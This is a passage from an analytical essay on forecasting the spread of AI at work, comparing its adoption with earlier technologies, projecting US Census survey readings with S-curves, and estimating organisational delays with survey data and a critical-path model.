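Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare AI with electricity, the personal computer and the internet, starting each at what they call the first usable product. They choose the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls for electricity, the first mass-market models of 1977 for computers, and the commercial opening of 1995 for the internet. For AI they choose GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

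| Technology | Start | Share of US workers using it for work | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1977 | 25% (1984) | 7 |
| Computer | 1977 | 46% (1993) | 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 42% (2001) | 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 45% (second quarter of 2026) | 7 |

Measured this way, AI has spread much faster than the computer and about as fast as the internet. Adoption at home looks similar. Generative AI reached 39 to 45% of adults in its fifth and sixth years. Home internet access reached that share in year 5 and personal computers only in year 22, though these older figures count households rather than adults.

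There is no matching worker figure for electricity, so Esposito and Zhang use factory power and report that motors supplied a tenth of it eight years after Niagara. The historical statistics in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* support this, listing 1.5 million horsepower of electric motors in 1904 out of a total of 13 million, or about 12%. But the lag would be 21 years if counted from the first factory motor in 1883.

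### Does the comparison hold up?

The start dates are the easiest part to challenge, because other researchers date the same technologies differently. Comin and Mestieri count from 1983 for the internet, twelve years earlier than Esposito and Zhang, and from 1882 for electricity, fourteen years earlier. GPT-2 is also a doubtful choice for the first usable AI product, since few people can have used it for their jobs. Counting from June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers, would shorten AI's time from seven years to six.

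Esposito and Zhang also date two other stages, the technical breakthrough and the product that became the mass-market standard. We can use these dates to test whether AI's faster adoption than the computer depends on the stage from which we start counting.

| Clock starts at | Computer: years to 46% of workers | Generative AI: years to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (microprocessor, 1971; AlexNet, an image-recognition system, 2012) | 22 | 13.5 |
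| First usable product (1977; 2019) | 16 | 7 |
| Mass-market standard (IBM PC, 1981; ChatGPT, 2022) | 12 | 3.5 |

AI took about nine years less than the computer to reach this level, whichever stage we count from. But the ratio varies with the starting stage. The computer took 1.6 times as long as AI in the first row and 3.4 times as long in the last. We can safely conclude that AI reached this level sooner, but not that it spreads at a fixed multiple of the computer's speed.

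Comparisons of adoption speed are misleading when the technologies are timed from different stages. Appel and colleagues call AI's adoption speed unprecedented and report that the internet took around five years to reach levels that AI reached in two. Esposito and Zhang find that the internet was adopted about as fast as AI. The two-year figure makes sense only if AI is timed from around the launch of ChatGPT, when the technology had already been in development for years. If the internet is timed from its commercial opening, the comparison is between AI's mass-market stage and an earlier stage of the internet.

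The measures also differ a little. The government survey behind the 1984 figure asked about computers in general, so a clerk at a mainframe terminal probably counted as a user. That would make adoption of the personal computer look faster than it was, and AI's lead would be larger than it appears.

AI also had a head start over the computer. In 1984 an employer had to buy a machine before anyone could use one, whereas in 2026 most office workers already had a device, a connection and a browser. Appel and colleagues list this infrastructure, which took decades to build, among the reasons for AI's fast adoption, and add that people can use a chatbot by typing or speaking, without special training. An AI system that needs its own sensors or machinery won't have the same advantage, but another AI service that runs on existing devices will, so its first use should follow AI's record more closely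 than the computer's.

All four technologies in the comparison succeeded. Comin and Mestieri likewise chose their 25 technologies from a dataset of 104, keeping major ones with data from many countries. Products that people tried and abandoned have no lag to measure. A forecaster can therefore use these histories to estimate how long a technology takes to spread if it does, but needs a separate estimate of how likely it is to spread. If a new kind of AI tool has a 70% chance of ever reaching 40% of workers, and an 80% chance of doing so within seven years if it ever does, its chance of reaching 40% within seven years is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

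Electricity is an extreme choice for comparison, even among successful technologies. David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown so long that they may include more revolutions than could have happened. A forecaster who assumes that a new product is comparable to electricity has already assumed much of what the forecast is meant to estimate.

The most serious limit of the comparison is that using a technology is different from reorganising work around it. A workforce in which 45% use AI is closer to a factory with electric motors in the basement than to one redesigned around electric power. Electric motors already drove a quarter of factory machinery in 1909, a decade before productivity took off. Computers followed a similar course. David was still trying to explain their disappointing effect around 1990, and American productivity growth picked up only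 in the mid-1990s, about 18 years after the first mass-market computers.

Yet the same two cases support a much earlier date if we align them by level of use instead of by years. Manufacturing productivity began to surge in 1919, when electric motors supplied about half of factory power. In the computer era, productivity growth picked up about two years after 46% of workers were using computers. Generative AI use reached 45% in 2026, so by this comparison a productivity surge could be close.

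Reorganisation may depend on how many people use a technology or on how long firms have had to learn, replace equipment and build new workplaces. Use and time grew together in the earlier cases, so we can't separate their effects. AI has reached the same level of use in far less time, so reorganisation would come sooner if it depends on use than if it depends on time. The obstacles Devine describes, such as serviceable old equipment and machines designed for another system, mostly took time to clear, which favours the slower forecast. But two cases are too few to rule out the faster one.

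### Choosing a range for each stage

It helps to write down the list of past cases before looking up how long each one took, because it is easy to pick the cases that give the answer one expected. The cases should match the forecast in three respects:

- **Stage.** Use arrival dates to forecast arrival, shares of workers to forecast first use, and changes in methods or productivity to forecast reorganisation.
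- **Requirements.** Ask whether the technology runs on equipment that people already own, and whether its main benefit depends on changing how they work.
- **Population.** A worldwide average includes countries that waited decades for a technology, so it is a poor guide to one rich country.

For a digital technology in the United States, this gives roughly the following ranges. The first-use figures are for reaching 40% of workers, a threshold that generative AI passed in November 2025. The figure for computers is a linear interpolation between the 1989 survey, when 37% of workers used a computer, and the 1993 survey.

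| Stage | Past cases | Interval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Internet, generative AI, computer | First usable product to 40% of workers | 6, 7 and 13 |
| First use | Generative AI, computer | Mass-market standard to 40% of workers | 3 and 9 |
| Reorganisation, by time | Computer, electricity | First usable product to faster productivity growth | 18 and 23 |
| Reorganisation, by level of use | Electricity, computer | About half of use to faster productivity growth | 0 and 2 |

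Suppose a company releases a new kind of AI agent for office work in January 2027, and we want to know when 40% of American workers will use such agents. Past cases suggest 2033 to 2040 if the release is only a first usable product, or 2030 to 2036 if it is already polished and cheap enough to count as a mass-market standard. The agent runs on devices that workers already have, so the internet and generative AI are closer matches than the computer. If the agent catches on at all, a reasonable first estimate is 2030 to 2034, with some probability left for dates up to 2040.

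Reorganisation needs its own, much wider range. If the timing depends on level of use, faster productivity growth could begin soon after about half of workers use the agent, which might be as early as the first half of the 2030s. If it depends on elapsed time, faster growth would begin between 2045 and 2050. The gains would then take years to build up, as they did through the 1920s. A sensible range for the start is therefore the early 2030s to 2050, and these histories don't justify a narrower one.

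Fast adoption by leading firms is weak evidence for the early end of this range, because these firms can be decades ahead of typical ones. General Electric and Keating Wheel were running electrically organised workshops in the 1890s, about 25 years before such methods became normal. Similarly, the software company that neared its goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year shows that a determined firm can change quickly, but typical firms may take much longer.

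A better argument for the early end is that AI may speed its own adoption. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might work out how to use a new technology well, as skilled workers did in the past. Electric motors could not redesign factories, so if AI can redesign offices, the historical intervals are too long. Earlier technologies give us no way to estimate by how much.

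## Projecting the current adoption curve

Once a survey has tracked a technology for a year or so, a forecaster can extend its adoption curve and compare the result with the estimate from earlier technologies. Forecasters often use the logistic curve, an S-shape that three numbers define:

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *y* is the share of firms using the technology at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the speed. The third number, *t*₀, is the midpoint, when use reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from the growth rule that produces this shape:

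growth in *y* per year = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

While *y* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and use grows by almost the same percentage every year. As *y* approaches *L*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

Rearranging the first formula turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(*y* / (*L* − *y*)) = *k* × (*t* − *t*₀)

Statisticians call the left-hand side the log-odds. It is the logarithm of the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that eventually will but haven't yet. It rises by *k* every year, so two measurements of adoption and an assumed ceiling are enough to draw the line.

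The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, separates two reasons for adopting:

growth in *y* per year = (*p* + *q* × *y*/*L*) × (*L* − *y*)

In the Bass model, the *p* term covers firms that adopt independently, and the *q* term covers firms that imitate earlier adopters. Suppose the ceiling is 100%, use stands at 25%, *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.5. Independent adoption then adds 0.01 × 75, or about 0.8 points a year, and imitation adds 0.5 × 0.25 × 75, or about 9.4 points. If *p* is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve with speed *q*. The *p* term matters most just after a launch, when there are few adopters to imitate, so the logistic curve is adequate for American firms' use of AI today.

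### When will half of American firms use AI?

Kent Applied lists every Census Bureau reading since the question changed in November 2025. The first is 17.3%, for the two weeks to 16 November 2025, and the last before the "Super Intelligence" wording is 24.6%, for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The table is worth checking against the Bureau's own figures, but the two sources can date the same reading differently. The Bureau gives 19.8% as of 3 May, which matches Kent Applied's figure for 19 April, because the Bureau used the date when collection ended and Kent Applied uses the end of the two weeks that the answers describe.

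With a ceiling of 100%, the calculation has four steps:

1. The readings are 46 weeks apart, or 0.882 years.
2. The log-odds are ln(17.3/82.7) = −1.565 at the start and ln(24.6/75.4) = −1.120 at the end.
3. The speed is the rise divided by the time, 0.445/0.882, or about 0.504 a year.
4. At 50% the log-odds are ln(50/50) = 0. The line still has 1.120 to rise, which takes 1.120/0.504 = 2.22 years from October 2026.

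That puts the date in late December 2028. The same steps with lower ceilings give very different answers.

| | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, November 2025 | −1.565 | ln(17.3/42.7) = −0.903 | ln(17.3/22.7) = −0.272 |
| Log-odds, October 2026 | −1.120 | ln(24.6/35.4) = −0.364 | ln(24.6/15.4) = 0.468 |
| Speed per year | 0.504 | 0.612 | 0.839 |
| Log-odds when half of firms use AI | 0 | ln(50/10) = 1.609 | none |
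| Years from October 2026 | 2.22 | (1.609 + 0.364)/0.612 = 3.22 | none |
| Half of firms use AI | late December 2028 | late December 2029 | never |

### Why a close fit proves little

The three curves are almost identical over the period with data and separate only later.

| Date | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2026 | 20.9% | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| Late November 2027 | 36.6% | 34.9% | 32.2% |
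| End of 2030 | 73% | 54% | 39% |

The reading for 3 May was 19.5%. All three curves missed it by about 1.5 percentage points, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Using all 24 readings instead of two barely helps, because a straight line accounts for 96% of the variation in the log-odds if the ceiling is 100% and 95% if it is 40%.

Early data contain plenty of information about growth but very little about what will eventually slow it. Sandberg and colleagues show that even perfect data may not be enough to identify the ceiling. If nothing slows growth until use reaches half its ceiling, curves with different ceilings are identical up to half the lowest ceiling. Early adopters may also behave differently from everyone else. The Census Bureau found that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but did not change significantly among smaller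 firms, which are the majority. The larger firms' curve could therefore be of little use for predicting where adoption among smaller firms would stop.

A computer can estimate the ceiling along with the speed and midpoint, but early estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that these estimates tend towards twice the current level, with the midpoint close to the present. For the Census series, that would mean a ceiling of about 49%, so about half of firms would never use AI. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that the bias can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of solar power, where official forecasts repeatedly showed installations levelling off, but installations kept growing.

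The Census readings have the opposite problem. Use grew faster in percentage terms in the second half of the period than in the first, so fitting a curve with no limit on its ceiling would put the ceiling above 100%, which is impossible for a share of firms.

S-curves can still be useful. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, tested an asymmetric version on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead and starting from only 5% of eventual use. That is impressive for solar output, which can grow a thousandfold, but less helpful for a share of firms, where a forecast of 36% would cover everything from 18% to 72%. Like the earlier historical comparisons, the database leaves out technologies that stalled. Tankwa (2026),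 in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, recommends treating S-curves as empirical regularities instead of laws, which seems right for AI.

The estimate of the ceiling therefore has to come from evidence other than the curve. A limit of 40% for all American firms looks low because more than 40% of those with 250 or more employees already use AI, as do 55% of Finnish firms with at least ten employees. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, use had reached 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance by January 2026. But most American firms are tiny, and firms in some industries show little interest. In retail, about 14% of businesses used AI in spring 2026 and about 17% expected to within six months. I would not rule out a ceiling below 50%.

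### From a date to a range

The two readings also contain sampling error, because the Bureau surveys only some firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that it estimates standard errors by leaving out parts of the sample in turn, and that a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of an estimate. The national readings typically fall about half a point from the fitted line, so half a point can serve as a rough standard error here. (Figures for single industries are much noisier. EIG, a US think tank, puts their standard errors at about 1 to 3 points.)

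An error of half a percentage point changes the log-odds by 0.005/(0.173 × 0.827) = 0.035 for the first reading and 0.005/(0.246 × 0.754) = 0.027 for the last. The combined error is √(0.035² + 0.027²) = 0.044, or 0.05 a year after dividing by 0.882 years. The 90% interval for the speed is 0.504 ± 1.645 × 0.05, or roughly 0.42 to 0.59. An error in the last reading also moves the starting point of the projection. With both effects included, sampling error moves the December 2028 date by about five months either way.

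A bigger uncertainty is that the speed has changed. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, a line fitted to the first twelve readings rises by 0.39 a year, and a line fitted to the last twelve rises by 0.65. The next table starts from the October 2026 reading and shows when half of firms would use AI at each speed.

| Ceiling | Speed of last twelve readings | Speed between first and last readings | Speed of first twelve readings |
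|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | June 2028 | December 2028 | August 2029 |
| 60% | March 2029 | December 2029 | January 2031 |
| 40% | never | never | never |

A report should give this whole range, with a probability for each ceiling, and should label those probabilities as judgements. Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on a ceiling close to 100%, 25% on one near 60%, and 15% on one below half. If the ceiling is close to 100%, there is perhaps a 95% chance that half of firms will use AI by the end of 2029. If it is near 60%, the chance is about even. The overall probability is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 70%. The forecast might then read: "There is about a 70% chance that half of US employer businesses will use AI by the end of 2029. If they ever do, it will probably happen between mid-2028 and early 2031. There is a 15% chance that they never will."

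Forecasts for nearer dates depend less on the ceiling. Take the earlier example of whether six consecutive surveys will average at least 35% by the end of 2027. The late-November figures above span only 4.4 points, from 32.2% to 36.6%. Because 35% falls within that range, the outcome is still uncertain.

### Depth needs a different chart

The logistic curve suits breadth of use, because adoption can't exceed 100% of firms. Depth of use often has no such limit. A household can buy a second car, and a firm can run ten AI agents for every employee.

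Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, tried to fit logistic curves to 5,700 technology-country pairs, covering about 115 technologies and more than 150 countries. Most of their measures, such as telephones per person or kilometres flown per person, included depth of use. They could not fit a curve to 23% of the pairs, probably because the data curved too little. In 92% of the remaining pairs, the logistic curve explained more than 90% of the variation.

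Those high scores were misleading, since any two series that both rise steadily will match closely. Comin and colleagues therefore checked whether each curve made sense. In 210 pairs, the curve implied that a country had started using a technology before anyone invented it. In others, use per person fell although nothing better had replaced the technology, as with cars in Tanzania. They counted a further 1,171 pairs as failures because the ceiling itself kept rising, as it did for air travel and electricity. In total, the logistic curve described 3,507 of the 5,700 pairs poorly. That total depends on their judgement about which ceilings move, but 2,336 failures remain without those pairs.

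They plotted the logarithm of use per person instead. Steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line and a slowdown as a downward bend, and the forecaster doesn't have to assume a ceiling. For AI, the vertical axis could show the logarithm of spending per employee or of tasks completed per worker. Measuring hours of use works for chatbots but will miss much of the growth in agents that run unattended. Extending the line by a year or two is safer than extending it by a decade, because the chart doesn't show when growth will slow.

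Depth should have its own chart because it can stay flat while breadth rises. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found that the average number of AI technologies per business changed little between September 2023 and June 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of US adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

### Signs that the projection is failing

A change in the survey is the easiest sign to spot. The line through all 24 readings projected 24.2% and 24.6% for the next two surveys, and the results were 24.2% and 25.0%. The projections were close, but the switch to "Super Intelligence" in these surveys could be hiding even faster growth. The Bureau also replaced its whole sample of firms after 26 July 2026, though the readings didn't jump at that point.

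A new product category is harder to see in the data. If firms that had no use for chatbots start buying agents, they add a second adoption curve to the first, which may change both the speed and the ceiling of total adoption. A forecaster who knows that such a product has arrived should make a new projection without waiting for the total to change.

The most useful routine check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the actual readings and the fitted line. They should scatter randomly above and below zero. In the Census series, with a ceiling of 100%, the first six readings are above the line, eleven of the next fourteen are below it, and the last four are above it again. This pattern means the line has the wrong shape. Adoption has been speeding up, so the projected date in the later part of 2028 may be too late if the recent pace continues.

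Firms' plans offer an independent check on the projection. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption matched this by the end of June. Firms surveyed from November 2025 to January 2026 expected use to reach 22% within six months, and readings from mid-May to late July averaged about 21%. Plans can also give early warning of a change in the speed of adoption. EIG noticed that planned use began to climb in August 2024, while current use stayed on its old trend until the start of 2025. If plans diverge from the fitted line in a similar way, that would be a good reason to redo the projection.

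## Estimating delays inside organisations

A projected adoption curve shows when firms will first use AI, but not when they will rely on it. To estimate the delay between first use and reliance, a forecaster can list the steps inside an organisation, judge how long each will take, and work out which steps have to wait for others.

### From a demonstration to daily reliance

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described many of these steps in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Claude Code is so easy to set up that a programmer at a large company could start as quickly as one at a start-up, but that start-ups still adopt such products "many months" sooner than, for example, a large company that sells food.

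Suppose the food company wants 3,000 programmers to use a coding agent. Someone has to find a use worth the effort, such as repairing the old ordering system, and then get funding. Amodei gives $50 million as an example of a sum that senior managers would have to defend, and they would then have to explain the plan to managers two levels below them. Lawyers read the contract, and security staff check what the agent can see and change. Engineers connect it to the company's code and set its permissions, which can mean rewriting older software that inspects code before release. Programmers learn to use the agent, and somebody decides who will check its work. Finally, the company redesigns the process, perhaps by moving people from writing code to reviewing it.

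Amodei sells the product, so he has reason to describe its adoption as fast, but this account includes delays that Anthropic would like to remove. He also said that some customers were already taking shortcuts in their purchasing procedures.

Patel doubted that these steps explain much. Companies hire people all the time, although a new employee takes months to become useful and may be a poor choice. An AI system can read a company's files in minutes, and the company can copy a system it has already vetted. Patel argued that if AI could do the work, bringing it in should be easier than hiring. Patel still paid people to pick the best clips from interview transcripts, because language models rated perhaps seven out of ten at the job and did not improve with feedback as an employee would.

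A forecaster can ask whether the organisation would hand over the work immediately if it had every approval. If not, the tool lacks a capability, and the forecaster should measure the organisational delay from the date a better version arrives. Including the wait for that version would make organisations look slower than they are.

### What British firms report about timing

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 private firms with at least five employees, carried out between February and May 2025. Its report, *AI Adoption Research* (2026), found that 71% of the firms that had adopted AI had considered it for about a year before deploying it, 11% for about two years, and 5% for three or more.

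Among firms that gave an answer, the average is about 1.3 years, counting "five years or more" as five. This figure is rough because firms rounded to the nearest year and the shortest period in the results is one year, so a firm that decided in six weeks may be among the 71%. It also leaves out firms that were still deciding. ChatGPT was less than two and a half years old at the time, so few firms could have been considering a chatbot for longer than that. The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not have known that staff were already using AI on their own.

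*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) covered the same topics again in a survey of 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reported the results, relying partly on an analysis by the lettings company Dwelly.

| Firm's position | 2025 | 2026 |
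|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to use AI | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Considers AI irrelevant to the organisation | 51% | 38% |

In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose by 16 percentage points in a year, but only 5% had been planning to adopt it. Even if all of those firms went ahead, at least 11 of the 16 points came from firms that had no plans a year earlier, assuming the two samples are comparable. American firms' plans predicted adoption fairly well over six months, but British firms' plans would have been badly misleading over a year.

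Firms evidently need little planning to start using a cheap, ready-made tool. In the 2025 survey, 71% of firms using AI to process or generate text had bought a finished product. Agents take more preparation. Among firms planning to adopt text tools, 48% expected to do so within a year, compared with 24% of those planning to adopt agents. Only 50 firms answered the question about agents, so sampling error could move the 24% figure by about 12 points either way.

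The obstacles differ by stage. Ingham reported that 65% of non-adopters in the 2026 survey cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return, so many of them had not completed the first step. Limited skills or understanding of possible uses was a problem for 78% of firms planning to adopt AI and 67% of those already using it. Budgets may also be undecided. Of the 104 firms in the 2025 survey that planned to adopt AI within a year, 47% had set no specific budget and 25% did not know what they had budgeted. DSIT's interviews suggest that small firms often just try a tool, while mid-sized and large firms tend to ask for a formal calculation of the return.

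These percentages do not measure how long each barrier delays a firm, so a forecaster needs dates from actual projects. A lack of skills might delay most firms by only a fortnight of training, while a security review that few firms mention might delay each of them by a year.

The surveys show that a business can use AI without relying on it much. In 2025, adopters had an average of 30% of their staff using AI, and half expected to have the same number of users in one to two years. Two-thirds said that AI output received significant human input or checking. In 2026, only 14% of businesses rated their AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

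### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Much of the cost of relying on a new technology is complementary investment in training, data, software and reorganisation. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2020) includes in this investment "co-invention", the new processes, products and business models that adopters of a general-purpose technology have to invent around it. An AI company can supply the same model to a bank and a hospital, but the hospital still has to work out a better way to discharge patients.

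National accounts record much of this effort poorly, because it produces no machine or building for statisticians to count. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom normally produces £100,000 of sales a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their usual work to clean data, write instructions and design checks. Five of them continue doing this in the second year. In the third year, everyone returns to their usual work, and the new process raises sales by 12%.

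| Year | Employees building the new process | Sales | Measured output per employee | Sales plus the value of the new process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £10.0m | £100,000 | £10.0m |
| 1 | 10 | £9.0m | £90,000 | £10.0m |
| 2 | 5 | £9.5m | £95,000 | £10.0m |
| 3 | 0 | £11.2m | £112,000 | £11.2m |

The last column values the new process at what the employees would otherwise have sold. By that measure, the firm produced as much in the first year as before, but measured output fell by 10% because nobody counted the new process as output. In the third year, measured output per employee rose by 18%, while full output rose by only 12%. Part of that 12% is a return on the £1.5 million the firm had invested. If a normal return, including wear and tear, is 20% a year, it accounts for £0.3 million, or 3 of the 12 percentage points. Over time, measured productivity dips and then rises above its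 starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

The dip also affects whether the budget is approved. The firm loses £1.5 million in sales over two years, then gains £1.2 million a year, so it breaks even after three and a quarter years. A manager who has to show a return within two years would turn the project down.

The effect can be large across an economy. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve*, adjusted US total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software. The adjusted level was 15.9% above the official one at the end of 2017. Their 2018 working paper put the difference at 11.3% at the end of 2004. It found that the effects were strongest for software, and small but growing for AI. The AI finding came four years before ChatGPT, so it can't be used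 to judge the size of AI's effect today.

The J-curve is easily misused to excuse weak productivity. The firm in the example would have had the same figures for its first two years if it had spent them building something useless, so weak productivity is not evidence that a boom is coming. To find out whether firms are investing, a forecaster has to look for direct signs of investment, such as training hours, spending on data systems, or staff taken off their usual work.

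### How use deepens after adoption

Account records show more about depth of use than a yes-or-no survey does. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers pay for and manage centrally. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI and the other two are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors, so the company had an interest in the result as well as control of the data.

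Total use, measured in output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model generates), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had adopted between January 2024 and June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. If the June total is 1, these early adopters' use rose to about 4 while total use rose to about 7. Early adopters therefore account for about 3 of the 6 units of growth, or half.

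Use accelerated in early 2026 in every group of firms, regardless of when they had bought the product. If each firm were following its own learning timetable, firms that bought at different dates would have sped up at different dates, so the fourfold rise is not a good measure of how fast a firm learns to use AI. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something was affecting customers broadly. A better model or product could do that, and so could longer answers, which raise the token count even when people do no more work with AI. Most of the growth came from ordinary ChatGPT, and relatively little from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

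Other measures of depth have hardly moved. The share of British businesses using at least one AI technology almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, according to the ONS. Yet *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that the number of AI tools in use had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. Both trends are compatible with the ChatGPT data, because a firm can use one tool four times as much without buying a second.

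Six months after an organisation adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, its users worked in many kinds of job. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users and executives about 9%, although many users had no recorded job title. Early-career employees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer, so the heaviest users often have the least authority to redesign a process.

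Executives' answers also suggest shallow use. Yotzov and colleagues questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two-thirds of them used AI in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee.

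These answers show neither a boom nor the dip of a J-curve. Most of the firms may not have invested enough to cause a dip, or the losses may have been too small for an executive to notice. Some had also adopted AI too recently for a three-year question to be a fair test.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the following three years, and by 2.25% in the United States. They expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so most of the gain would come from deeper use within firms. Executives know their own firms well, but they may be poor judges of how a new technology will change them. The executives predicted that AI would cut employment by 0.7%, while American employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

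### Which organisations start sooner

Large companies were early buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise. Chatterji and colleagues compared US public companies that had adopted it with those that had not. The median adopter had 2,934 employees, and the median non-adopter had 424. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than others. Some non-adopters may have been using a rival's product, so these figures cover adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise, not of AI in general.

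This is compatible with Amodei's account of start-ups moving first, because a sample of public companies leaves out start-ups, and a five-person firm has little need for a centrally managed workspace. Large firms often start sooner but take longer to reach all their staff. Among the companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, larger ones used it less per employee. DSIT found the same pattern in Britain in 2025, where 36% of large firms used AI compared with 14% of firms with five to nine employees, but the share of staff using it at adopters was 20% in large firms and 38% in the smallest.

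Past investment also helps predict adoption. ChatGPT Enterprise adopters had previously spent more per employee on research and on selling, general and administrative costs, which economists use as a rough measure of organisational capability. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* cites emerging data that the best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI. The spending or the management may not be the cause, because whatever makes a firm well run or willing to invest might also make it interested in AI.

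*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) gives stronger causal evidence by studying remote work. Firms that were keen on technology might have chosen both remote work and AI, so Schubert used the fact that some firms faced outside pressure to offer remote jobs because they recruited in labour markets where their competitors were likely to offer them. The paper estimates that an extra 10 percentage points of remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of a firm's job adverts mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points in 2023 and 2024. A comparison of occupations within the same firm gives an effect of 0.7 points.

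Schubert argues that remote work forced firms to build digital systems and hire technical and managerial staff, and that these complementary investments then made AI cheaper to introduce. But the effect was larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that remote work had gone badly at these firms and that they turned to automation to compensate, which is a different route to adoption from having good systems. Job adverts also show what firms ask of new recruits but miss employees who quietly experiment with AI. The finding is more useful for ranking firms by how quickly they are likely to adopt AI than for predicting a delay in months.

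### Adding up the steps

A forecaster who has the steps and their times can calculate how long an organisation will take. The forecaster adds up the times of steps that run one after another and, where steps run at the same time, counts only the longest. Project managers call the chain of steps counted this way the critical path.

The next table applies this to a software firm, a hospital and a public agency. The software firm's total is ten months. The company that set out to double its merged pull requests took that long, after setting the goal, to have AI write about 90% of them. The split of those months between steps is invented. All the hospital and agency figures are invented too, because DSIT's 2025 survey left out health care and public administration, so its one-year average should not be applied to them. For a real forecast, the dates of an organisation's last few software purchases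 would be better evidence than any national survey.

| Step | Can start after | Software firm (months) | Hospital (months) | Public agency (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a use | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Get budget | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 3. Pass legal and security review | 1 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 4. Connect data and permissions | 2 and 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 5. Train staff | 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6. Set up checking | 2 and 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
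| 7. Redesign the process | 4, 5 and 6 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Total if nothing overlaps | | 14 | 46 | 49 |
| Total with overlap | | 10 | 32 | 35 |

For the hospital, the calculation is 3 + 9 + 8 + 12 = 32 months. Review takes longer than getting the budget, so it determines how long the second stage takes, and setting up checks determines the length of the third. For the agency, the calculation is 3 + 12 + 8 + 12 = 35 months, and the slow steps are the budget and the data.

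Speeding up a step helps only if other steps are waiting for it. If the hospital found the money in two months instead of five, it would save nothing, because the review would still take nine. If it cut the review from nine months to three, it would save only four months, because finding the money would then be the slowest step, at five. The agency would gain nothing from a faster review. A government that wanted the hospital and the agency to adopt AI sooner would have to help them in different ways.

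The type of task can matter as much as the type of organisation. A hospital might start drafting routine letters with AI within a few weeks but need years to rely on it for diagnosis. In October 2026, about a quarter of US businesses in health care and social assistance were using AI, close to the national average. Most of these businesses are probably small clinics and care providers, so the figure is weak evidence about hospitals, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole sector is slow to start.

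Three complications usually make the true total longer than this calculation suggests.

- **Uncertain steps.** Suppose budget and review are each equally likely to take four or eight months, independently of each other. Each takes six months on average. But both finish within four months only a quarter of the time, so the average wait for the later one is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 months. The more steps run in parallel, the more likely it is that one of them runs late.
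- **Fixed dates.** If an agency can request new money only once a year, an idea that arrives at a random time waits six months on average before anyone considers it. An idea that just misses the date waits almost a year.
- **Abandoned projects.** If a project has a 90% chance of surviving each of the seven steps, its chance of surviving all of them is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The total applies only to the projects that finish.

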